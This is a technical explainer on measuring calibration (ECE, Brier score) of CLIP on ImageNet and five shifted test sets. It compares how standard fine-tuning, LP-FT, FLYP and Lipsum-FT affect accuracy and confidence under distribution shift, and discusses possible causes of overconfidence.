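# Calibration under Distribution Shift after Robust Full Fine-Tuning of CLIP

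## What is calibration, and how is it measured for CLIP on shifted ImageNet sets?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. Given a photograph and a list of category names, it can pick the name that fits best without any training on those categories, and assign a probability to its choice. This probability, called the model's confidence, is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right. A model is calibrated when 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level.

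To raise CLIP's accuracy on a particular task, people usually fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on labelled images. This improves accuracy on images like the new training images but often lowers it on other kinds, so researchers have designed "robust" fine-tuning methods to limit the loss. These methods don't necessarily keep the model's confidence trustworthy on unfamiliar images, which matters when people act on that confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) gives the example of a clinic that sends only low-confidence images to a physician for review. The physician would not see images that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

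### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Both output vectors with the same number of dimensions, and CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector is the cosine of the angle between them. OpenAI trained the encoders together on image-caption pairs from the web with a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch.

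The text encoder can then supply a classifier for any list of classes, as OpenAI's paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) showed. For each class, one writes a description such as "a photo of a violin" and encodes it. In practice most evaluations write 80 descriptions per class from OpenAI's templates and average the 80 vectors. With $v$ for the image vector, $t_k$ for the text vector of class $k$ and $s$ for a scale that CLIP learned in pretraining, the probability of class $k$ is

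$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s\, v \cdot t_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s\, v \cdot t_j)}$$

The logit of class $k$ is $s\, v \cdot t_k$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence is that largest value. Zero-shot CLIP is this classifier without fine-tuning.

In OpenAI's released models, the scale is about 100, so a difference of 0.01 between two cosines becomes a difference of 1 between two logits, which makes one class 2.7 times as probable as the other. A cosine difference of 0.03 makes it 20 times as probable. Fine-tuning moves the vectors, and even small movements can change the confidence a great deal without changing the ranking of the classes.

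Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the image encoder. Most of this literature uses the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, whose image encoder is a vision transformer with about 86 million weights that cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Standard fine-tuning initializes a linear classifier with the text vectors, then trains both the classifier and the image encoder with cross-entropy loss. Other methods keep the text encoder and update it too.

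*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports that standard fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet's own test images from 68.33% to 81.53%, while its average accuracy over five differently distributed sets fell from 58.39% to 57.50%. Robust fine-tuning methods try to get the 13-point gain without the drop. The paper also examines how fine-tuning affects the model's confidence, and it proposes CaRot, a method intended to protect both accuracy and calibration.

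### ImageNet and the five shifted sets

ImageNet-1K is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images that researchers use for testing. Since the fine-tuning happens on ImageNet, test images from the same collection are in-distribution (ID). Images that show the same kinds of object but come from elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD). Five such sets are standard:

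- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs. Its makers followed the original collection procedure closely, and it covers all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-R ("renditions") has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other artificial depictions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural photographs from 200 classes, not the same 200. Its makers kept images that a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, got wrong.
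- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet has photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 match ImageNet classes, and evaluations use only those.

The "OOD average" in this literature is the unweighted mean over the five sets, so ImageNet-A counts as much as ImageNet-Sketch, which is almost seven times as large.

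Three of the five sets lack most of the ImageNet classes, so confidence on them depends on whether the softmax runs over all 1,000 classes or only those in the set. Suppose that, over all 1,000 classes, CLIP gives "violin" a probability of 0.45 and gives the classes absent from the test set a total of 0.25. Dropping the absent classes raises the confidence to 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 for the same image and the same prediction. Accuracy also rises or stays the same, because a prediction outside the set's classes is always wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy can therefore shrink or grow.

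For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, Minderer and colleagues keep only the logits of the 200 relevant classes before they compute accuracy and calibration, and they describe this as following the literature. Oh and colleagues write that some of the shifted sets hold a subset of the 1,000 classes, but they don't state which classes enter the softmax for their CaRot results. Their training and evaluation settings come largely from FLYP, an earlier robust method. The public code for FLYP, released with the paper *Finetune like you pretrain*, evaluates ImageNet and all five shifted sets and builds heavily on the code of a still earlier method, WiSE-FT. Given that lineage and the convention Minderer and colleagues describe, the CaRot numbers more likely use a softmax over the shared classes, but this is an inference. Comparisons between methods in one paper should hold either way if every method gets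 the same treatment, but comparisons across papers are less reliable on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

### From the definition to a number

Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true class and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

This is top-label calibration, which concerns only the class the model predicts. A stricter definition requires the whole list of probabilities to be right. For example, among images to which the model gives "cello" a probability of 0.1, one in ten should be a cello, even when the model predicted "violin". Almost all results on fine-tuned CLIP use the top-label version.

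The definition does not lend itself to direct measurement. Nearly every image has its own confidence value, and one image cannot show an accuracy of 73%. The usual solution is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and to compare averages within each bin. For $N$ images and $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

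where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Zero is the best value. An ECE of 0.07 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 7 percentage points in a typical prediction's bin.

In an invented example of how the number can change under a shift, a model classifies 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 shifted images, and its predictions fall into three bins.

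| Bin (mean confidence) | ImageNet: images | Accuracy | Share × gap | Shifted: images | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.25) | 200 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| Middle (0.50) | 300 | 0.52 | 0.006 | 320 | 0.35 | 0.048 |
| High (0.90) | 500 | 0.88 | 0.010 | 480 | 0.65 | 0.120 |
| ECE | | | **0.026** | | | **0.188** |

Mean confidence barely changes between the two sets, from 0.650 to 0.642, while accuracy drops from 65.6% to 45.4%. ECE rises sevenfold, mostly because of the high-confidence bin, where the model is wrong about a third of the time at a confidence of 0.9. ECE could have stayed near 0.026 if confidence had fallen along with accuracy. A model that loses accuracy under shift can therefore remain well calibrated, but only if it also becomes less confident.

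ECE takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so errors in different bins cannot cancel. In the ImageNet columns, average confidence and average accuracy over the whole set differ by only 0.006 because the model is slightly underconfident in two bins and slightly overconfident in the third.

### What ECE misses

Errors within a bin can still cancel, and this makes the number of bins matter. With few wide bins, overconfident and underconfident predictions end up together and ECE comes out too low. With many narrow bins, each holds few images, its measured accuracy is noisy, and the absolute value turns that noise into apparent miscalibration. Minderer and colleagues derive the size of the second effect for a version of ECE that squares the gap. In a bin with $n_i$ images it inflates the squared gap by

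$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\bigr)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence.

Dividing ImageNet-A's 7,500 images evenly among 100 bins leaves 75 in each. In a bin whose true accuracy is 0.5, the measured accuracy differs from the true value by about 0.046 on average, by chance alone. With 10 bins of 750 images, the average difference is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore have a measured calibration error of several hundredths on ImageNet-A from binning alone, which is not small compared with the values that papers report.

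The variance of $A$ is largest when accuracy is near 50%, so the inflation also depends on how accurate the model is. Minderer and colleagues found an example in BiT, a family of residual networks from Google, where the more accurate models had lower ECE with one bin count and higher ECE with another. Work on CLIP calibration compares zero-shot and fine-tuned models with different accuracies, so there is reason to distrust ECE differences of 0.01 or less, though not larger ones.

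ECE also pools all classes, so errors in different classes can cancel out. Suppose that in the bin around 0.7 a model is right 50% of the time when it predicts "fig" and 90% of the time when it predicts "cello", with equally many of each. The bin's accuracy is 70% and its gap is zero, even though the model is overconfident on "fig" and underconfident on "cello". *Improving Zero Shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi Modal Models* (2023) found that CLIP gives "fig" the highest average logit of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is one sign that its scores are not comparable across classes.

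A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On a set with equally many images of 1,000 classes, a program that labels every image "fig" with confidence 0.001 is right 0.1% of the time and has an ECE of exactly zero. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in real models. Minderer and colleagues describe a family of networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, that was underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Its ECE improved as image corruption increased, because corruption tends to push most models towards overconfidence, which offset the initial underconfidence. A low OOD ECE therefore has to be interpreted alongside the ID ECE and the accuracy.

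### Other measures

Adaptive ECE uses the same formula as ECE but sets the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of predictions, rather than dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal widths. This avoids nearly empty bins and makes bins narrower where predictions are concentrated. Minderer and colleagues used equal-count bins throughout, while Oh and colleagues used equal-width bins for their main results.

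Class-wise ECE looks at one class at a time. For class $k$ it sorts all $N$ images by $p_k$, whether or not $k$ was the prediction, and compares the mean $p_k$ in each bin with the fraction of images whose label is $k$. It then averages the result over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{Class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \text{conf}_k(B_{m,k}) \bigr|$$

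Its values look very small next to those of ordinary ECE because most images have a probability close to zero for most classes. They cannot exceed $2/K$, which is 0.002 for ImageNet.

In *General Response*, their reply to reviewers of an early version of the CaRot paper, Oh and colleagues report adaptive and class-wise ECE for zero-shot CLIP. Adaptive ECE was 0.0561 on ImageNet and 0.0729 on the OOD average, against 0.0570 and 0.0736 for ordinary ECE, so where the bin boundaries fall makes almost no difference here. The class-wise ECE of 0.0020 on ImageNet is harder to accept. It is the highest value the measure can take, which only a model that was almost always wrong could reach, and CLIP is right on 68% of these images. Temperature scaling, a uniform adjustment of the logits, barely changed ordinary ECE in this case, yet the class-wise value after scaling is 0.0003. The 0.0020 figure must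 come from another definition or from a mistake, so the class-wise column is of little use for ranking methods.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, averaged over images:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( p_{ik} - [y_i = k] \bigr)^2$$

where the bracket is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 2. A model that gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 gets 0.999, so the Brier score exposes the ignorance that ECE overlooks. With only two classes, labels $y$ of 0 or 1 and a single forecast $h$ for label 1, the score splits into two parts:

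$$\mathbb{E}[(h - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h - c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[c(1 - c)]$$

Here $c$ is the actual frequency of label 1 among cases that received the same forecast. The first part is calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when forecasts are calibrated, and it shrinks as the model gets better at separating cases by label.

Combining accuracy and calibration in the Brier score is also a drawback, because a more accurate model can have a better score despite worse calibration. Minderer and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a line that predicts the Brier score from classification error and comparing how far each model falls from it. The relations between model families were largely the same as with ECE.

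### The zero-shot reference

Any claim that fine-tuning damages calibration needs a starting point. Oh and colleagues supply one for zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder:

| Test set | Classes shared with ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68.33 | 0.0570 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 61.93 | 0.0548 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 77.71 | 0.0541 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 49.95 | 0.0967 |
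| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 48.26 | 0.0850 |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 54.17 | 0.0780 |
| OOD average | | 58.39 | 0.0736 |

Average ECE on the shifted sets is less than 0.02 higher than on ImageNet, and ECE is slightly lower on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, the model's accuracy is below 50%, 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but its ECE is only 0.085. Its confidence must therefore have fallen by most of those 20 points, unlike the confidence of the model in the three-bin example.

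These values differ from those Minderer and colleagues plotted for CLIP on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. When a reviewer asked why, Oh and colleagues answered in *General Response* that they used 10 bins and ViT-B/16, while the earlier study used 100 bins, ViT-B/32 and a ResNet-50. They also said they averaged the text vectors over many descriptions per class and could not tell whether Minderer and colleagues had done so.

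The explanation is plausible, and results in the CaRot paper partly test the encoder's effect. Replacing ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 more than doubles zero-shot ECE on ImageNet-A, from 0.0967 to 0.2048, but changes it by about 0.001 on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. The encoder can therefore account for a large discrepancy on ImageNet-A. On the other two sets, the cause would have to be the bins, the descriptions or the choice of ViT-B/32.

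Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot CLIP is generally well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues judged it well calibrated for its accuracy. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found zero-shot CLIP models better calibrated than other models, including fine-tuned CLIP, on both ID and OOD sets, but only after temperature scaling had corrected every model's overall confidence. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that, without this correction, CLIP models were overconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. They had a higher ECE than supervised models on both sets, even though they were more accurate on ImageNet-R.

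The two later findings are compatible if the CLIP models were mainly overconfident in a consistent way, since a uniform correction removes that kind of error. The low raw values in the table would then reflect OpenAI's specific models and their learned scale more than contrastive pretraining in general.

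## Do standard fine-tuning, LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT keep CLIP calibrated?

Zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder has an average ECE of 0.0736 on the five shifted sets. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises it to 0.0914 with Lipsum-FT, 0.1468 with LP-FT, 0.1836 with FLYP and 0.2186 with standard fine-tuning (FT). LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT are robust in the usual sense, since they make the model more accurate on those sets than zero-shot CLIP, but they also make its confidence less trustworthy there.

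### The training procedures

Standard fine-tuning trains the image encoder together with a linear classifier that starts from the text vectors. Its cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$ for an image of class $y$. Oh and colleagues trained for 10 passes (epochs) through the training images, with batches of 512 and a learning rate of 0.00003. WiSE-FT, introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averages the weights of a model fine-tuned this way with the zero-shot weights.

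The starting classifier is the only part of FT that protects accuracy under shift, and it helps only a little. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) tested ViT-B/16 on all the shifted sets except ObjectNet. Average accuracy was 57.1% when fine-tuning started from the text vectors and 55.6% when it started from an all-zero classifier. More training steps or a higher learning rate reduced accuracy on the shifted sets further.

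LP-FT stands for linear probing, then fine-tuning. The first stage keeps the image encoder fixed and trains only the classifier. The second stage trains both, starting from the classifier that the first stage produced. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, justified this order with a simplified model in which the encoder is a matrix $B$, the classifier (or "head") is a vector $w$, and the output for an input $x$ is $w^\top B x$. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$, their targets in $Y$ and a squared-error loss, the gradient for the encoder is

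$$\nabla_B L = 2\, w\, (X B^\top w - Y)^\top X$$

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Training therefore changes how the encoder treats directions that occur in the training data, but not directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, but a shifted input with a large component in the perpendicular directions still gets the old features, which the head no longer fits. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The gradient is also proportional to the error $XB^\top w - Y$, so if the head is already good, the error is small and the encoder changes less.

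Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on ten distribution shifts, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. On average, it was 10 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on OOD data and 1 point more accurate on ID data. But their theory mainly concerns heads that start out random, and CLIP's text vectors already form a classifier with 68% accuracy on ImageNet. The version of LP-FT that Oh and colleagues tested discards these vectors. It trains a randomly initialized classifier for five epochs with the encoder fixed, then trains both for another five. The encoder therefore gets half as much training as in their FT, which could by itself affect calibration.

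FLYP, from *Finetune like you pretrain*, has no separate classifier to train and continues CLIP's contrastive training on ImageNet. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and write a caption for each from its class name and a randomly chosen template.
2. Encode the images and captions as unit-length vectors $v_i$ and $t_i$.
3. Update both encoders to lower the contrastive loss over the batch.

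With $s$ for CLIP's scale, the loss is

$$\sum_i -\log \frac{\exp(s\, v_i \cdot t_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s\, v_i \cdot t_j)} \; + \; \sum_i -\log \frac{\exp(s\, v_i \cdot t_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s\, v_j \cdot t_i)}$$

The first sum compares each image with all the captions in the batch, and the second compares each caption with all the images. Classification works as in zero-shot CLIP, but with the fine-tuned encoders.

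Intuitively, reusing the pretraining loss should preserve the match between images and text that made CLIP robust. *Finetune like you pretrain* describes the benefit as poorly understood, but its experiments rule out some simple explanations. Updating both encoders with the same text descriptions but an ordinary cross-entropy loss gave lower accuracy than FLYP, so updating the text encoder isn't enough. The FLYP loss also treats two images of the same class in one batch as a mismatch, and correcting this apparent flaw reduced accuracy.

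Lipsum-FT keeps FT's linear classifier and cross-entropy loss and adds a penalty. At each step it generates $M = 80$ meaningless texts of eight random tokens and encodes them with the original text encoder. It then compares the dot products of these text vectors with the image's vector from the model in training, $v(x)$, and with its vector from pretrained CLIP, $v^0(x)$:

$$\frac{1}{2M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl( v(x) \cdot t_m - v^0(x) \cdot t_m \bigr)^2$$

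Nam and colleagues call the negative of such a dot product the energy of an image-text pair. They measured how much energies changed during fine-tuning and found that methods with smaller changes kept more of their in-distribution accuracy under shift. Lipsum-FT limits this change directly, but lets the image vectors move as long as their similarity to arbitrary text stays about the same. When Nam and colleagues instead penalized all movement of the image vectors, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 43.4%, compared with 49.9% for Lipsum-FT. Lipsum-FT's additional computation lengthened training by about 20%.

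### Accuracy and ECE with ViT-B/16

Oh and colleagues report the following values for the four methods. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ECE.

| Test set | Zero-shot | FT | LP-FT | FLYP | Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.33 / 0.0570 | 81.53 / 0.0884 | 82.47 / 0.0505 | 82.69 / 0.0635 | 83.30 / 0.0384 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.93 / 0.0548 | 71.66 / 0.1468 | 72.71 / 0.0894 | 72.73 / 0.1171 | 73.60 / 0.0516 |
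| ImageNet-R | 77.71 / 0.0541 | 70.14 / 0.1164 | 72.84 / 0.0613 | 71.35 / 0.0967 | 75.90 / 0.0426 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.95 / 0.0967 | 44.01 / 0.3000 | 49.31 / 0.2051 | 48.52 / 0.2435 | 49.90 / 0.1290 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26 / 0.0850 | 49.11 / 0.2544 | 50.28 / 0.1659 | 49.84 / 0.2200 | 51.40 / 0.1023 |
| ObjectNet | 54.17 / 0.0780 | 52.56 / 0.2753 | 54.45 / 0.2124 | 54.86 / 0.2383 | 54.38 / 0.1315 |
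| OOD average | 58.39 / 0.0736 | 57.50 / 0.2186 | 59.92 / 0.1468 | 59.40 / 0.1836 | 61.04 / 0.0914 |

The LP-FT column shows that calibration on ImageNet is a poor guide to calibration under distribution shift. LP-FT's ECE is slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's on ImageNet, but its average ECE on the shifted sets is twice the zero-shot value. Lipsum-FT has the lowest ECE on ImageNet and also beats zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and, by only 0.003, on ImageNet-V2. It is worse than zero-shot CLIP on the other three sets, by 0.054 on ObjectNet.

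Lost accuracy does not explain the miscalibration. On ImageNet-Sketch, FT is slightly more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, yet its ECE is three times as high. FT loses the most accuracy on ImageNet-R, but its ECE there is lower than on the other four OOD sets.

### How far confidence falls under shift

A model's mean confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE. Mean confidence minus accuracy is the average gap across the bins, counting overconfident bins as positive and underconfident ones as negative. ECE averages the same gaps without their signs, so it is at least as large as this difference. The two are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin.

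For FT, LP-FT and FLYP, the assumption of overconfidence is reasonable. *General Response* describes all three as generally overconfident across the data and says that lowering their confidence calibrates them well. The opposite assumption also gives implausible numbers: if FT were underconfident in every bin on ImageNet-A, its mean confidence would be 0.14. Adding ECE to accuracy gives these estimates:

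| Method | ImageNet: accuracy | Mean confidence | ObjectNet: accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.815 | 0.904 | 0.526 | 0.801 |
| LP-FT | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.545 | 0.757 |
| FLYP | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.549 | 0.787 |

FT's accuracy falls by 29 points from ImageNet to ObjectNet, but its confidence falls by only 10. Its confidence on ObjectNet implies about 800 correct predictions per 1,000 images, but it gets 526 right. LP-FT and FLYP both lose 28 points of accuracy, while their confidence falls by 12 and 10 points respectively. Most of the calibration error on ObjectNet therefore arises because confidence falls too little on unfamiliar images. A smaller part is overconfidence already present on ImageNet.

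On ObjectNet, Lipsum-FT has nearly the same accuracy as LP-FT and FLYP, and its mean confidence can be at most 0.68. Its better calibration there must therefore come from lower confidence.

### A second set of measurements

Nam and colleagues independently measured ECE for zero-shot CLIP, FT and Lipsum-FT with the same encoder. They trained five models per method, which gives some idea of random variation. The values below are averages over the four shifted sets that both groups used.

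| Method | ImageNet: Oh and colleagues | ImageNet: Nam and colleagues | Four shifted sets: Oh and colleagues | Four shifted sets: Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.046 |
| FT | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.204 | 0.134 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.064 |

The groups report errors of different sizes, but in both sets of results FT roughly triples the zero-shot ECE under shift. Lipsum-FT stays much closer to the zero-shot value, though still above it.

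Fine-tuning doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the zero-shot values also differ, even though both groups used OpenAI's weights. Differences in binning, image processing or class descriptions could contribute. Training also differed. Both groups ran FT over about the same number of images, but Nam and colleagues used a third of the other group's learning rate and kept the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy.

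Their standard deviations for ECE on ImageNet and its shifted sets never exceed 0.004. The CaRot paper has no error bars for ECE, but if its runs varied by a similar amount, the large differences between its methods are not random noise. ECEs from the two groups are still not comparable, because the choice of set-up changes ECE by far more than 0.004.

Nam and colleagues also report the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p_y$ on test images. It uses no bins, so binning artifacts cannot explain changes in it. On ImageNet-Sketch, it rose from 2.245 for zero-shot CLIP to 2.550 after FT, even though accuracy rose from 46.7% to 48.0%. The fine-tuned model therefore assigned the true class a lower probability on (geometric) average, as one would expect if its mistakes had become more confident.

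They found a starker case on DomainNet, which has 345 classes of images in several visual styles. After fine-tuning on photographs, ECE barely changed on photographs, from 0.025 to 0.024, but rose from 0.021 to 0.184 on sketches.

The CaRot paper's Lipsum-FT accuracies on ImageNet and the four shared shifted sets match those of Nam and colleagues to the last printed digit, with a zero added, but its ECE values are quite different. Oh and colleagues probably copied the accuracies and measured ECE on a model of their own. If so, the accuracy and ECE in each of those five cells describe different models. This problem does not affect the ObjectNet cell or the confidence limit of 0.68 calculated from it, because Nam and colleagues did not test ObjectNet, so both of the cell's numbers must come from Oh and colleagues.

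### ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14

Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison, without Lipsum-FT, on a smaller convolutional encoder and a larger transformer.

| Encoder | Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 59.83 | 0.0624 | 42.52 | 0.0955 |
| ResNet-50 | FT | 76.21 | 0.0983 | 41.97 | 0.2804 |
| ResNet-50 | LP-FT | 76.25 | 0.1042 | 41.62 | 0.3274 |
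| ResNet-50 | FLYP | 76.16 | 0.0516 | 42.70 | 0.2127 |
| ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 75.55 | 0.0590 | 70.93 | 0.0711 |
| ViT-L/14 | FT | 85.26 | 0.0993 | 65.98 | 0.2036 |
| ViT-L/14 | LP-FT | 84.74 | 0.1056 | 64.11 | 0.2521 |
| ViT-L/14 | FLYP | 86.19 | 0.0729 | 71.44 | 0.1470 |

FT roughly triples the zero-shot OOD ECE on every encoder, so using the larger model does not reduce this effect. FLYP multiplies it by 2.1 to 2.5. The most extreme result is LP-FT with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where accuracy is 18.6% and ECE is 0.5184. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is about 0.70, even though it misclassifies about four in five images.

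The table above follows the main text of the CaRot paper, but the appendix swaps the FT and LP-FT rows for ViT-L/14, which makes LP-FT appear to be the better method. The main text is more likely to be right. *General Response* matches it, although both may derive from the same spreadsheet. Nam and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet-R as 80.4% after FT and 73.8% after LP-FT. The two disputed rows contain 80.21% and 75.36%, and the main text lists 80.21% for FT.

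LP-FT's reported results on ViT-B/16 also vary. In *General Response*, its ECE was 0.0695 on ImageNet and 0.1935 on the OOD average, compared with 0.0505 and 0.1468 in the final paper. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower, at 82.17%, a figure the final paper still lists in a separate comparison with additional methods. Random variation of the size that Nam and colleagues measured would not produce the 0.047 difference in average OOD ECE, so the training settings probably changed.

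On ViT-B/16, LP-FT is better calibrated than FLYP on the shifted sets with the final value but worse with the earlier one. It is also worse than FLYP on the other two encoders. LP-FT looks better calibrated than FT on ViT-B/16 with either value, but worse on ResNet-50 and, if the main text is right, on ViT-L/14. These results don't support a general claim that LP-FT improves calibration. FLYP's advantage over FT is modest but holds on all three encoders.

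### Why fine-tuned models become overconfident

The simplest explanation is that the ImageNet labels used as training targets are "hard": they assign probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - [y = k]$, with the same bracket as in the Brier score. These derivatives are all zero only when the true class has probability 1. Once the model classifies a training image correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 always lowers the loss further. High confidence is justified on training images that the model has learned to classify, but it carries over to new images, where the model is wrong more often. FLYP's contrastive loss has the same property because it is also a cross-entropy loss, with the captions in the batch as the classes.

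Some experiments on CLIP fit this explanation. In *General Response*, Oh and colleagues added mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. OOD ECE fell to 0.1806 with FT and from 0.1935 to 0.1426 with LP-FT, but OOD accuracy also fell, by 3.5 points with FT and 2.6 points with LP-FT.

The CaRot paper has a cleaner test using label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. Oh and colleagues applied it to contrastive fine-tuning like FLYP's, with one additional penalty on the image encoder's last layer. OOD ECE fell from 0.1803 to 0.1262, while OOD accuracy stayed at about 59.5%. Label smoothing removed about half of the excess ECE over zero-shot CLIP. But it would lower confidence whatever had raised it, so the result doesn't establish that hard labels caused the overconfidence.

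The amount of training data may also matter. In another experiment in *General Response*, Oh and colleagues cut ImageNet to 116,000 images, with about 1,280 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. FLYP's OOD ECE was then 0.0929, about half its value after training on the full set, and its OOD accuracy was a point higher. If the number of epochs stays the same, fewer images mean fewer updates and so less movement away from pretrained CLIP. But FT's OOD ECE was 0.2266, slightly worse than with the full data.

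#### Distorted features

Feature distortion is a second candidate. The theory of Kumar and colleagues concerns accuracy, but a mismatch between old features and a new head could plausibly make confidence unreliable too. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, derived a similar result for contrastive fine-tuning with a fixed text encoder. They treat the image encoder as a matrix, $W_0$ before training, and replace the contrastive loss with a linear approximation. Training then ends at

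$$W = W_0 (I - P) + W^\star$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions that the training images span and $W^\star$ is the smallest matrix that best fits the new task. Fine-tuning overwrites everything the encoder had learned in the spanned directions and preserves the rest.

Measurements on CLIP do not match this theory well. If fine-tuning changed features only along the directions in the training data, the features of ImageNet images should move more than those of shifted images. Kumar and colleagues had observed this in a ResNet-50 with self-supervised pretraining. In CLIP, Nam and colleagues found no significant difference in feature movement between ImageNet and its shifted sets, and on DomainNet the features of shifted images moved more. LP-FT did reduce the movement, as the theory predicts, but its accuracy on the four shifted sets was 53.3%, compared with 57.1% for FT. Oh and colleagues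 found LP-FT more accurate than FT with ViT-B/16, so the benefit of LP-FT for CLIP seems to depend on the training settings.

The mismatch is less surprising because the linear theory assumes that the training data leave some input directions uncovered. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are more than enough to span all 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Kumar and colleagues mention that the theory could still apply under the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats the network as linear in its weights. The relevant dimension is then the number of weights, which is 86 million for CLIP's image encoder, far more than the number of training images. However, this approximation may be poor for a real network fine-tuned for 10 epochs.

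This account of which features move fails for CLIP, but limiting changes to the model's outputs does improve calibration. Nam and colleagues compared several penalties that keep the model close to pretrained CLIP. In their results, a penalty on weight changes barely lowered the average ECE over the four shifted sets, from 0.134 for FT to 0.131. A penalty on departures from zero-shot CLIP's predicted probabilities lowered it to 0.073, and Lipsum-FT lowered it to 0.064.

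These results are the most direct evidence available on why fine-tuning changes CLIP's calibration. They suggest that the change in how images relate to text matters more than how far the weights move, although a stronger penalty on the weights might have done better. The role of hard labels is still unclear, because matching zero-shot probabilities both softens the targets and keeps the model close to its zero-shot behaviour, and it could work for either reason. Lipsum-FT's penalty uses no class labels, which favours closeness to the zero-shot model as the explanation in its case.

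#### A growing classifier

The third explanation applies to LP-FT in particular. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied the classifier's norm, the overall size of its weights. During linear probing the features are fixed, and a linear classifier usually cannot separate all the training examples. The loss therefore never gets close to zero, and the classifier's weights keep growing. In full fine-tuning the encoder can also change to reduce the loss, so the classifier's weights grow less.

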